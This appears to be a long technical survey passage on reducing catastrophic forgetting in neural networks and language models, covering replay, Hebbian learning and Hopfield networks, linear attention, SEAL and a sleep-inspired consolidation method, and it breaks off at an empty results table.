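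Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts, after which its score on other questions fell by 89% with ordinary finetuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Updating every slot that the new text used caused much more forgetting, so the benefit depends on which slots are updated as well as on having them. They compare their selection method to EWC's importance estimates, but the method uses a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words.

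Adding such slots to an existing model may work less well. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports fast learning with little forgetting. But *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a clear trade-off between learning and forgetting in a half-billion-parameter model. Sparse updates raised the model's score on medical exam questions by 2.5 points and kept two measures of older abilities within about a point of the original. LoRA and full finetuning learned more but damaged those abilities.

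### When to use it

Weight protection is most useful when the old data are no longer available and the model will be told which task it is performing, or when a pretrained model already has most of the features it needs. It can also supplement replay, as synaptic intelligence (SI) did for brain-inspired replay.

A developer without a language model's original training data can often still use replay, because similar text is available. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found severe forgetting with standard LoRA. Replaying text that approximated the original training data reduced forgetting by a factor of about three without reducing new learning. Adding a mild penalty for drifting from the original model reduced it by a factor of more than seven, also without reducing new learning. A stronger penalty nearly eliminated forgetting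 but slightly impaired new learning. Combining replay with a drift penalty is therefore also worth trying when considering EWC for a language model.

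## Hebbian learning and associative memory

The methods in the previous section restrict gradient descent, which engineers did not take from the brain. Hebb's rule, Δ*w* = η · *x* · *y*, is an alternative learning rule that needs no error signal. Engineers have used it to store patterns and to give language models a temporary memory. They have also tried, with far less success, to use it in place of backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients for every layer of a network.

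### Keeping the weights finite

Suppose a unit has one input, *x* = 1, and its output *y* is the weight times the input. With a starting weight of 1 and η = 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 to the weight. That raises the output to 1.1, so the next step adds 0.11. The weight grows by 10% each time, to 2.6 after ten steps and almost 14,000 after 100. Allowing negative activities doesn't stop the growth. Lecture slides from MIT show that the squared length of a unit's list of weights grows at a rate proportional to *y*², which is never negative.

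The standard correction comes from Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*. It subtracts a term that grows with the unit's own response:

Δ*w*ᵢ = η · *y* · (*x*ᵢ − *y* · *w*ᵢ)

In the example, a weight of 1 now stays at 1, and a weight of 0.5 rises towards 1. With many inputs, the squares of the weights tend to add up to about 1. Oja suggested that real synapses might face a similar limit because they compete for a resource such as receptor molecules.

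Oja also showed that, for inputs that average zero, such a unit's weights settle on the principal component, the combination of inputs that varies most. If two inputs have equal variance and usually rise and fall together, both weights end up at about 0.71 and the unit's output reflects what the inputs share. This is useful for compressing data, but the combination that varies most may not be the one that matters for a task.

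### Storing patterns in a Hopfield network

An associative memory returns a whole stored pattern when it receives a part of it or a noisy version. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, showed how to make one with Hebb's rule. In the usual version, each of *N* units is either +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. To store a set of patterns, the program sets each weight to

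*w*ᵢⱼ = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

where the sum runs over the patterns. Each pattern thus adds its outer product, the table of all products of two of its entries. Two units that usually agree across the patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually disagree get a negative one.

To recall a pattern, the program sets the units to a noisy version of it and updates them one at a time. Each unit adds up the other units' states, multiplied by the connecting weights, and takes the sign of the total as its new state. The program stops when no unit changes.

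It always does stop, because each change lowers a quantity that Hopfield called the energy:

*E* = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ

Here *s*ᵢ is the current state of unit *i*, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of units. The stored patterns lie at or near the bottoms of valleys in this energy, and recall moves the network downhill from its starting state.

Suppose a network of four units stores one pattern, (+1, +1, −1, −1). Without the factor 1/*N*, the weight between the first two units is +1, as is the weight between the last two, and the other four weights are −1. If the second unit starts with the wrong sign, the state is (+1, −1, −1, −1) and its energy is 0. The second unit's input is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it switches to +1. This restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −6.

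### How many patterns fit

All the patterns share the same weights, so they interfere with one another. When a network of *N* units holding *P* random patterns is in one of its stored states, each unit receives a signal of size 1 from that pattern and random noise from the others, with a standard deviation of about √(*P*/*N*). With 0.138 patterns per unit, the noise is about 0.37, enough to flip roughly 0.4% of the units. Each wrong unit adds to the noise on the rest. These errors stay few below a critical ratio of patterns to units, but above it they spread until the state no longer resembles the pattern.

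In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network nearly always kept five patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half were kept with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different states. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (1985), Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated that large networks can hold at most 0.138 random patterns per unit. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 138 patterns, each with about 15 wrong units. They also confirmed a stricter limit for recall without errors, which is *N*/(2 ln *N*) patterns for *N* units, or about 72 patterns for 1,000 units.

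Adding patterns beyond the limit makes every memory irretrievable. Physicists also call this catastrophic forgetting, although the cause here is too many stored patterns. Hopfield pointed out that keeping each weight within a fixed range prevents this. New patterns then gradually replace the oldest.

The network is a worse way to store data than a plain list. A network of 1,000 units has 499,500 distinct weights, which take up about half a megabyte at one byte each. A list of about 4,000 patterns would fit in the same space, and a program could search it for the closest match without interference between patterns. Hopfield networks are more interesting as a model of how brain tissue might store memories, because they need no central search and still work when some units fail.

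### Unlearning and dream sleep

Storing patterns also creates stable states that match none of the stored patterns. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer's *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983) gives the example of a network that has learned "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", but may also recall "Walter, grey" because grey resembles black and white equally.

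Hopfield and colleagues weakened spurious states by running Hebb's rule in reverse. In a network of 32 units that held five patterns, they started from a random state, let the network settle, and reduced the weights by 0.01 times the outer product of the state it reached with itself. They repeated this many times. Before unlearning, random starts led to the most accessible pattern three times as often as to the least accessible one. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4, and fewer starts ended in spurious states. Each repetition raises the energy of the state the network reaches, so unlearning affects easily reached states most, which explains the more even access. Hopfield and colleagues say that explaining why it weakens spurious states so much takes a more detailed analysis. Too much unlearning also destroys the real memories.

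In the same issue of *Nature*, Crick and Mitchison's *The function of dream sleep* (1983) proposed that the brain does something similar in REM sleep, and that "We dream in order to forget." They suggested that the brain stem stimulates the cortex more or less at random while the usual inputs and outputs are shut off. This excites unwanted patterns of activity, and a "reverse learning" mechanism then weakens the synapses that support them.

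The two groups reached the idea of unlearning independently, although it is often described as an algorithm borrowed from dreaming. Hopfield and colleagues write that higher brain function did not motivate their model, and Crick and Mitchison learned of it only after submitting their own paper. The simulations show that reverse learning could help a network of this kind, but they are not evidence that it happens in REM sleep. The replay experiments described earlier mostly concern slow-wave sleep and point to the strengthening of recent memories, so they neither support nor rule out the proposal.

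Unlearning greatly raises capacity. Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, estimate that it lets a network hold roughly 0.86 patterns per unit if up to 2% of the units may be wrong, and about 0.59 if recall must be perfect. But the process must be stopped at the right time, which depends on how many patterns the network holds.

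Marinari and colleagues also combined unlearning with limits on the weights. When a large network with limited weights was presented with 0.4 patterns per unit, it retained about 0.043 patterns per unit under Hebb's rule alone and 0.139 after the best amount of unlearning. The higher figure is about as many as a Hebbian network with unlimited weights can hold before it collapses, and the limited network doesn't collapse when more patterns arrive.

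### Daydreaming

Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, removed the need to stop in time. Each step of their rule strengthens one stored pattern *x*, chosen at random, and weakens the state σ that the network reaches from a random start:

*w*ᵢⱼ ← *w*ᵢⱼ + (1/τ*N*) · (*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − σᵢσⱼ)

The constant τ sets how slowly the weights change. If the network settles into the same pattern that the step strengthens, the two terms cancel and the weights stay the same. Random patterns remained stable up to one pattern per unit, the theoretical maximum for symmetric weights. But at that load, the network could recall a pattern only from an essentially perfect copy. With 0.4 patterns per unit, it could correct starting states in which about 15% of the units were wrong.

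Real data are rarely random, and similar patterns usually interfere more in a Hopfield network. Serricchio and colleagues therefore generated patterns by combining a limited set of shared features. At one pattern per unit, the network still corrected large errors in these patterns, although it could no longer correct errors in random ones. They infer that it could store more than one correlated pattern per unit, but they did not test higher loads on this synthetic data. The network also learned to recall the shared features themselves, though it was never trained on them individually.

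On MNIST digits shrunk to 196 black-and-white pixels, the network reliably stored between 80 and 160 images, or 0.4 to 0.8 per unit. When it trained on more than 10,000, it stopped storing individual images and settled into states that resembled the average image of each digit. It also responded to new images much as it did to ones it had trained on. This is an appealing model of how general knowledge might emerge from many episodes, but the network is a weak classifier. Trained on just the ten average digits, it labelled 67.5% of new images correctly. Assigning each standard MNIST image to the nearest class average, without a network, gets about 82%.

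A fairer engineering rival is the pseudo-inverse rule, which computes the weights in one calculation from all the patterns together. It too can store one pattern per unit, but a synapse could not carry it out, because each weight depends on the whole set of patterns. Doi, Ohzeki and Ricci-Tersenghi (2026), in *Daydreaming algorithm for Biased Patterns*, compared the two rules in networks of 500 units with 200 patterns. They subtracted each unit's average across the patterns first, because patterns with many more +1s than −1s otherwise cause trouble. These are the approximate shares of wrong units that each rule could correct:

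| Share of +1s in the patterns | Pseudo-inverse | Daydreaming |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 15% |
| 80% | 5% | 15% |

Doi and colleagues traced part of daydreaming's advantage over the pseudo-inverse rule to the unequal strength its weights give to different directions in the data. The pseudo-inverse rule gives roughly equal strength to every direction the patterns span, while daydreaming gives some directions much more. When the researchers made daydreaming's strengths equal without changing the directions, the network could correct clearly fewer errors. Daydreaming, a local rule, is more accurate here than the pseudo-inverse calculation, but it needs far more computation.

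A drawback of daydreaming is that it needs the original patterns throughout training. In the test with 1,000 units and 400 patterns, it took about 256,000 steps, or 640 repetitions of each pattern, so the method amounts to replay from a buffer that holds every pattern. The claim that it needs no tuning depends on the balance between learning and unlearning built into its formula. When Marinari and colleagues varied the amounts of learning and unlearning separately, recall was poor unless the two were nearly equal, although a wide range of ratios worked once they limited the weights. Doi and colleagues saw recall get slightly worse after long training on patterns that were both correlated and biased.

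### From Hopfield networks to attention

In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield found another way to raise capacity. Apart from a constant, the energy of the 1982 network is −1/(2*N*) times the sum of the squared overlaps between the current state and each stored pattern. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power, so that the closest pattern dominates the sum. If the overlap is 10 with the right pattern and 5 with a wrong one, squaring makes the right one count 4 times as much, and a fourth power 16 times. With a power of *n*, capacity grows in proportion to *N*ⁿ⁻¹. Later researchers used an exponential, which makes the right pattern count almost 150 times as much in this example and makes capacity grow exponentially with the number of units.

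In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to patterns made of ordinary numbers. Given a query *q* and stored patterns *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, one step of recall is

*q*(new) = Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with *p*ᵢ = exp(β *x*ᵢ·*q*) / Σⱼ exp(β *x*ⱼ·*q*)

The result is a weighted average of the stored patterns that favors those most similar to the query, and a larger β favors them more strongly. If a query's similarities to three patterns are 4, 2 and 1, then β = 1 gives the patterns weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With β = 3, the first pattern's weight is more than 0.99, so the step returns almost exactly that pattern.

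This is nearly the formula for attention in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each token, attention compares a query with a key for every token it may look at and returns

Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, with *p*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of each key. The two match if β = 1/√*d*, except that attention compares the query with the keys *k* but returns separate values *v*. Training determines how the model computes queries, keys and values from the text. A transformer layer also takes just one step, whereas a Hopfield network can repeat the step until it settles.

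The Hopfield interpretation explains attention after the fact. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention in 2014 so that a translation program would not have to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers. The transformer followed in 2017, three years before Ramsauer's paper. Attention's success is therefore not a success for a mechanism borrowed from the brain. Removing attention from a transformer would test how much attention contributes, but it would not test the Hopfield interpretation.

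The new networks are also much less like a brain than the original. They store each pattern separately, so their storage grows with every pattern added. Marinari and colleagues note that the energy function requires interactions among more than two neurons at once, which are hard to reconcile with ordinary synapses. Krotov and Hopfield later proposed a version with only pairwise connections, but it needs extra units to represent the memories.

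James McClelland, one of the founders of CLS theory, proposed in a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR that today's AI systems have complementary learning systems "in a sense". The talk, *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, used the modern Hopfield network to relate these systems to the brain's. The most natural reading is that a transformer's weights correspond to the neocortex, because they acquire general knowledge slowly, and that attention over the current text corresponds to the hippocampus, because it can retrieve a detail after a single exposure without changing the weights.

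The comparison fits fast storage and recall well, but a standard transformer has no equivalent to the replay that CLS theory describes. Once a passage leaves the context window, the model loses it unless someone saves it elsewhere or trains the weights on it.

### Fast weights and linear attention

Hebb's rule has a more direct role in networks with fast weights, which change while the network processes its input. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system in which one network learns by gradient descent to write temporary weights into another. In one version, each change is the outer product of two patterns that the first network produces. Jimmy Ba and colleagues used a simpler rule in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016):

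*A* ← λ*A* + η*hh*ᵀ

Here *h* is the network's current activity, *hh*ᵀ is the outer product of *h* with itself, and λ, a number below 1, makes old memories fade. This update is Hopfield's storage rule with gradual forgetting.

Ba and colleagues tested a network with fast weights by giving it strings of letters paired with digits, then asking for the digit paired with one of the letters. With 20 hidden units, it made errors on about 2% of strings, while an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, made errors on about 61%. With 100 hidden units, neither made any errors, so on this task fast weights helped only when the network was small.

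The same rule appears when one removes the exponential from attention. The output for a query is then Σ *v*ᵢ(*k*ᵢ·*q*), which equals (Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ)*q*. The model therefore doesn't have to keep the separate keys and values. It can keep one matrix *S* and update it for each token:

*S* ← *S* + *vk*ᵀ

Each entry of *S* changes by the product of one number from the key and one from the value, which is Hebb's rule with a learning rate of 1. This method is called linear attention because its computing time grows linearly with the length of the text. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out in 2021 that it is equivalent to the fast weights of the early 1990s.

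Linear attention uses much less memory than ordinary attention on long texts. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, *S* has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per token, or 25.6 million for 100,000 tokens. But *S* can hold at most 128 keys that don't interfere with one another. As in a Hopfield network, adding more associations makes recall of the existing ones less accurate.

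Engineers reduced this problem by moving away from Hebb. Suppose the matrix links a key of length 1 to the value 3, and the text then links the same key to 5. The Hebbian update adds the two, so the key retrieves 8. The delta rule instead stores only the difference between the new value and what the matrix currently returns:

*S* ← *S* + β(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ

With β = 1, the key now retrieves 5. Engineers have used this error-correcting rule since 1960. Two language models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, use versions of it in about three of every four layers and a form of full attention in the rest. The attention layers store each token separately, which helps the models find exact details in a long text.

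In all these systems, gradient descent still trains the lasting weights, including those that produce the keys and values, and the Hebbian part only stores temporary associations. Dragon Hatchling, a language model that Adrian Kosowski and colleagues introduced in 2025 as a link between transformers and the brain, is also trained with backpropagation and uses Hebbian changes to connections as its working memory. It rivalled GPT-2, a transformer design from 2019, at sizes of up to a billion parameters. This is some evidence that Hebbian updates work for storage, but little evidence about whether they could train the lasting weights.

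### Training deep networks without backpropagation

Backpropagation sends an error from the output back through every layer, and neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this the way computers do. A network trained by Hebb's rule needs no backward pass, so each layer could learn as soon as it receives its input. This might also suit low-power chips.

If every unit in a layer followed Oja's rule independently, they would all learn the same principal component. SoftHebb, which Adrien Journé and colleagues extended to deep networks in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2023), makes the units compete so that they specialise in different patterns. For each small patch of an image, a softmax turns the units' responses into shares that add up to 1. Each unit then moves its weights towards the patch in proportion to its share, with a correction like Oja's to limit their growth. Only a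 simple linear classifier, trained at the end on the last layer's output, uses labels.

SoftHebb scored 99.4% on MNIST, compared with about 99.7% for ordinary networks trained with backpropagation. The gap was wider on harder images, where SoftHebb scored 80.3% against about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 27.3% against about 76% on ImageNet.

SoftHebb's smaller networks and lack of labels could explain part of the gap. SimCLR, a 2020 method, also learns features without labels and adds a linear classifier, but trains with backpropagation. It scored 69.3% on ImageNet with a larger network, so the lack of labels cannot explain most of the gap.

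Some Hebbian networks match backpropagation when both methods train the same architecture. In a 2025 study, Julian Jimenez Nimmo and Esther Mondragón trained one architecture both ways on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, and each version scored 75.2%. But they had searched for an architecture that suited Hebbian learning, and backpropagation scores about 20 points higher with an architecture that suits it. A better test would compare the best networks that each method can train with the same amount of compute.

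Oja's analysis suggests why depth is a problem for Hebbian learning. A Hebbian layer learns patterns that are common in its input, whether or not they help with the task. In photographs of birds, sky and branches may vary much more than the wing markings that separate two species. Backpropagation uses errors on the task to adjust early layers, so they can learn to detect the markings. A purely Hebbian layer receives no such signal, and later layers cannot recover details that it discarded.

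One remedy is to add a signal that the whole network receives, such as reward, as a third factor alongside Hebb's two. Each connection keeps a fading record of recent joint activity and changes only when the signal arrives. *Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) uses such a rule in networks of coupled oscillators with separate sleep phases. Replay in a REM-like phase raised success in a maze by 45.5 percentage points, and separating waking from sleep let the network learn 67% more before it became unstable. The experiments are deliberately small, and Trappe does not present them as competition for large-scale reinforcement learning. A single reward signal also carries much less information than a separate gradient for each weight.

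No leading language model learns its lasting weights with a Hebbian rule. Developers could consider using Hebbian updates as a compact temporary memory inside a network trained by backpropagation, and the delta rule is the version to try first. Replacing backpropagation makes sense only when the hardware can't support it and the task is simple enough that the loss in accuracy is acceptable.

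## Adding knowledge to a language model's weights

To have a language model keep a text after it leaves the context window, a developer can train the model's weights on that text, but this may damage what the model already knew. The simplest protection is to mix some of the old pretraining text into the new training data, which is a form of replay.

### Mixing in old text

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested this on a large scale. They trained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English dataset, then trained it further on 200 billion tokens of German web text, with a fixed share of every batch drawn from the Pile.

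Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same in every run, so each replayed token replaced a new one. In a run of 100 billion tokens with 5% replay, the model trains on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. They replayed the old text in its original order, because reshuffling it made no noticeable difference, and did not try to select the most useful passages.

Pretraining usually ends with a very small learning rate, and a model that continues training at that rate forgets little but learns German less well. Raising the rate to its earlier peak and then lowering it again improves learning but increases forgetting, which is why replay is needed.

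Each result below is a loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. The English loss was 2.17 before the German training began.

| Share of old text | English loss | German loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
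| Joint training from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 |

A loss of 2.17 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct token, and a loss of 3.56 to about 3%. Replaying 1% of old text prevented about half of this damage. Replaying 25% prevented almost 90% of it and raised the German loss by only 0.05. With 25% replay, the average of the two losses matched that of joint training on 500 billion tokens, but a developer who already has the pretrained model needs to train on only 200 billion more.

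Forgetting was much milder when the new data were SlimPajama, a newer English collection that overlaps with the Pile. The loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 2.44 without replay and to 2.23 with 5% replay. For a model with about 10 billion parameters, the loss on the Pile rose from 1.75 to 1.98 without replay and to 1.79 with it, while the loss on the new text was 2.00 either way.

Replaying 5% old data is a reasonable starting point when the new text resembles the old, but a new language needs more. Differences between mixtures appear early in training, so short trials are informative. Developers have used much larger shares. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek replayed 30% old data while training an existing model on a further 6 trillion tokens.

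Memorising the replay buffer is hardly a problem here, though it is a serious one when the buffer holds a few hundred images. The run with 25% replay drew 50 billion tokens from a store of 300 billion, so it didn't have to repeat any.

### Old text can also help with the new task

Fine-tuning usually involves far less new data than this, and developers who add old text do so to prevent forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that the old text can also improve performance on the new task. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in total. Only 4 million tokens of distinct text came from the target domain (mathematics, code or instruction following), but they could repeat that text several times during training.

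To match the loss of a model trained with replay, a model trained without it would need 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

One likely reason is that a model trained repeatedly on a small dataset starts to memorise it, and fresh text from elsewhere limits this. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) interprets a similar result this way. It found that the effect was stronger in small models and that domains far from the pretraining data gained most from replaying that data. Kotha and Liang's results also suggest that replay helps most when the target material was rare in pretraining. When they moved three-quarters of the code into the first stage of training, replay in the second stage no longer helped.

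Replay does not make up for leaving specialised data out of pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared models whose pretraining included music data with models trained on it only in fine-tuning. More replay slowed overfitting, but the models pretrained with music data had a lower loss on music at every level of replay.

The learning-rate schedule can matter more than replay. Kotha and Liang trained models on the target data as the final part of pretraining, with one continuous schedule. Even without replay, this was 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning. Someone adapting a published model can seldom do this, because it requires a copy of the model saved before the learning rate was lowered.

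Kotha and Liang also tested replay on Llama 3.1, a published model with 8 billion parameters. They lacked its original training data, so they replayed similar public text. Replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. They added the replayed text to the new text without removing any of the new text, so the models with replay trained for longer. A mixture that is half replayed text takes twice as many steps.

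### Training on the model's own answers

The source of the training answers also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning the answers come from someone else, while in reinforcement learning the model writes its own.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a robot-control model and on a 3-billion-parameter language model that learned to do mathematics, answer science questions or use software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare ones that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning, with no replay and no penalty for drifting from the original model, left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply for mathematics.

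The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ *p*₀(*y*) · log(*p*₀(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

where *p*₀(*y*) and *p*(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model gives A 60% of the time, B 30%, and a wrong answer 10%. One fine-tuned version gives A 66% of the time and B 33%. Another gives A 1% and B 98%. Both are right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 0.14 for the first and 2.33 for the second. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first outcome because it reweights answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning produces the second if every answer in the training set happens to be B.

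The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. A developer can monitor it using only the new task's data.

In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues identified the set of correct answers closest to the original model's. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns to give, not from the algorithm. Rewriting training answers in a form the model is already likely to produce might capture some of the benefit.

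*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In its simulations, however, supervised fine-tuning could cause less forgetting when the original model's answers clustered around a single type. Reinforcement learning caused less when there were several clusters, which is probably closer to how language models behave.

Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model sometimes writes, so it cannot teach a fact the model would never guess. To learn such a fact, the model needs text that contains it.

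### Hope: blocks that learn at different rates

Some recent designs for learning from new text are explicitly inspired by the brain. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer as having two extremes of memory. Attention adapts to every token but keeps nothing after the session, while the feedforward layers keep what they learned in pretraining but don't change afterward. The paper's Hope architecture fills the gap with a chain of feedforward blocks that continue to learn, each at its own rate.

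Block number ℓ collects gradients for *C*ℓ steps and then changes its weights once:

θℓ ← θℓ − Σ η · ∇*L*

where the sum covers those *C*ℓ steps. If one block changes every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the first changes ten times for each change in the second. The fast block can adapt to recent text but soon overwrites it, and the slow block holds on to information for longer.

A slow block is one that trains on larger batches, which fits the statistical argument for slow learning in CLS theory. But the chain has no equivalent of replay, because the slow blocks learn from the same text as the fast ones.

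*Nested Learning* reports that Hope improves continual learning and the handling of long texts while remaining competitive as a general language model. But *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors, says that Hope only postpones forgetting, since the model must fit new knowledge into the same number of weights.

### SEAL: rewriting before learning

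*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) changed the training text instead of the network. Its method, SEAL, is modelled on how students rewrite lecture notes before an exam. The researchers tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model and short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model could understand the passages when they were in its prompt, but without them it answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

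SEAL adds a passage to the weights in two steps:

1. The model reads the passage and lists its implications.
2. A program trains a low-rank adapter, the kind used in LoRA, on the passage and the list.

Before this, SEAL uses two rounds of reinforcement learning to teach the model to write more useful lists. In each round, the model writes five lists for each of 50 practice passages. SEAL trains a separate copy of the model on each list and tests the copies on questions about the passage. It then fine-tunes the model on the list from each passage that led to the best answers.

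These are the percentages of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own list, no practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage's exact wording barely improved the model's ability to answer questions. Training on restatements of the content helped considerably, and the restatements improved with practice.

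The wording of the request mattered about as much as the practice. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, it scored 49.4% without practice and 55.6% after two rounds. When they asked for a long list of implications, it scored 49.3% without practice.

Practice also takes a lot of computation. One round requires 750 short training runs, which take about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Every practice passage needs questions with known answers.

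SEAL does nothing to prevent forgetting. When the model took in eight passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined.

### Google's sleep method, step by step

Behrouz and colleagues combine Hope and SEAL and add a way to move knowledge between blocks. In its October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, Google Research describes the result as a way for language models to keep learning new facts while forgetting less.

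Each block in this version is a mixture of experts, which means that it contains several smaller networks and a router that chooses which of them process a token. When a fast block is due to change, the model stops taking in new text and "sleeps":

1. **Compute.** The program calculates the fast block's new weights from its accumulated gradients but does not apply them yet.
2. **Consolidate.** It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the fast block's new weights, lacks that block's temporary experts, and has a new low-rank expert in the next, slower block. The program trains only this new expert, so that the student behaves like the teacher.
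3. **Update.** It applies the new weights, clears the fast block's temporary experts for reuse, and switches on the new expert in the slower block.
4. **Dream.** The model writes training text for itself and learns from it.

The order of the first three steps matters because the program has to copy the fast block's old knowledge before the block changes and that knowledge is lost.

Consolidation needs no stored text because the teacher writes the examples. It is therefore a form of generative replay, in which the language model serves as its own generator. Training uses two signals. First, the student writes text, and the program compares its probabilities for each token with the teacher's. Second, the student sees the beginning of a text by the teacher and completes it, earning the reward

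*r* = γ · *r*(meaning) + (1 − γ) · *r*(wording)

The first part is 1 if a separate model judges that the two endings mean the same, and 0 otherwise. To get the second part, count the edits needed to turn one ending into the other, divide that count by the length of the longer ending, and subtract the result from 1. The second part is set to 0 if the endings differ too much. If the meaning matches and a 20-token ending needs four edits, γ = 0.5 gives a reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

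Dreaming is SEAL with two main changes. First, while the model writes a dream, each router also activates a randomly chosen expert, which is meant to mix in unrelated knowledge. Second, the program scores each dream by the gradient it would produce and keeps the highest-scoring ones, plus a few at random. As in SEAL, it trains a separate copy of the model on each remaining dream and rewards the dreams that improve performance.

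Behrouz and colleagues compare consolidation to slow-wave sleep, dreaming to REM sleep, and clearing the temporary experts to the pruning of synapses. The parallels are loose. The program prevents interference by freezing the existing weights and putting new knowledge in a separate expert, which avoids the shared weights that are central to CLS theory. Dreaming also requires a passage and a way to score the answers, both supplied from outside. The main components (distillation, low-rank experts and SEAL's training loop) all come from machine learning.

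### Where the gain in factual knowledge comes from

Behrouz and colleagues repeated SEAL's test with the same kind of model and passages:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four levels (full method) | 48.9% | 46.2% |
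| Full method without gradient-based selection | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Full method without random experts | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Full method without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

With one passage, the full method gains 17.0 points over the base model. SEAL, which has no sleep framing, gains 14.8 points, or 87% as much. Removing dreaming lowers the full method's score by 13.2 points, to only 2.3 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on text the model wrote itself.

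With the added parts, the method scores 2.2 points higher than SEAL, a difference of roughly 21 of the 974 questions. Without the gradient-based selection of dreams, the lead falls to 0.4 points. The other additions matter more with 200 passages, where going from two levels of memory to four adds 1.9 points, random experts add 1.5, and the full method leads SEAL by 3.0.

A better prompt might work as well as the full sleep method. Without reinforcement learning, SEAL scored 49.4% by asking the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, compared with 48.9% for the sleep method. The comparison is rough but reasonable, since the two papers' baselines differ by less than a point. A stronger test would use the same prompt in the sleep method and see whether it beats the 55.6% that SEAL reached with that prompt after reinforcement learning.

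### Mathematics and puzzles

The mathematics tests used consolidation without dreaming. The closest competing method is on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which a model given a verified solution trains a copy of itself that is not given the solution. These scores are averages over 16 attempts for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. HMMT, like the AIME, is an American mathematics competition.

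| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
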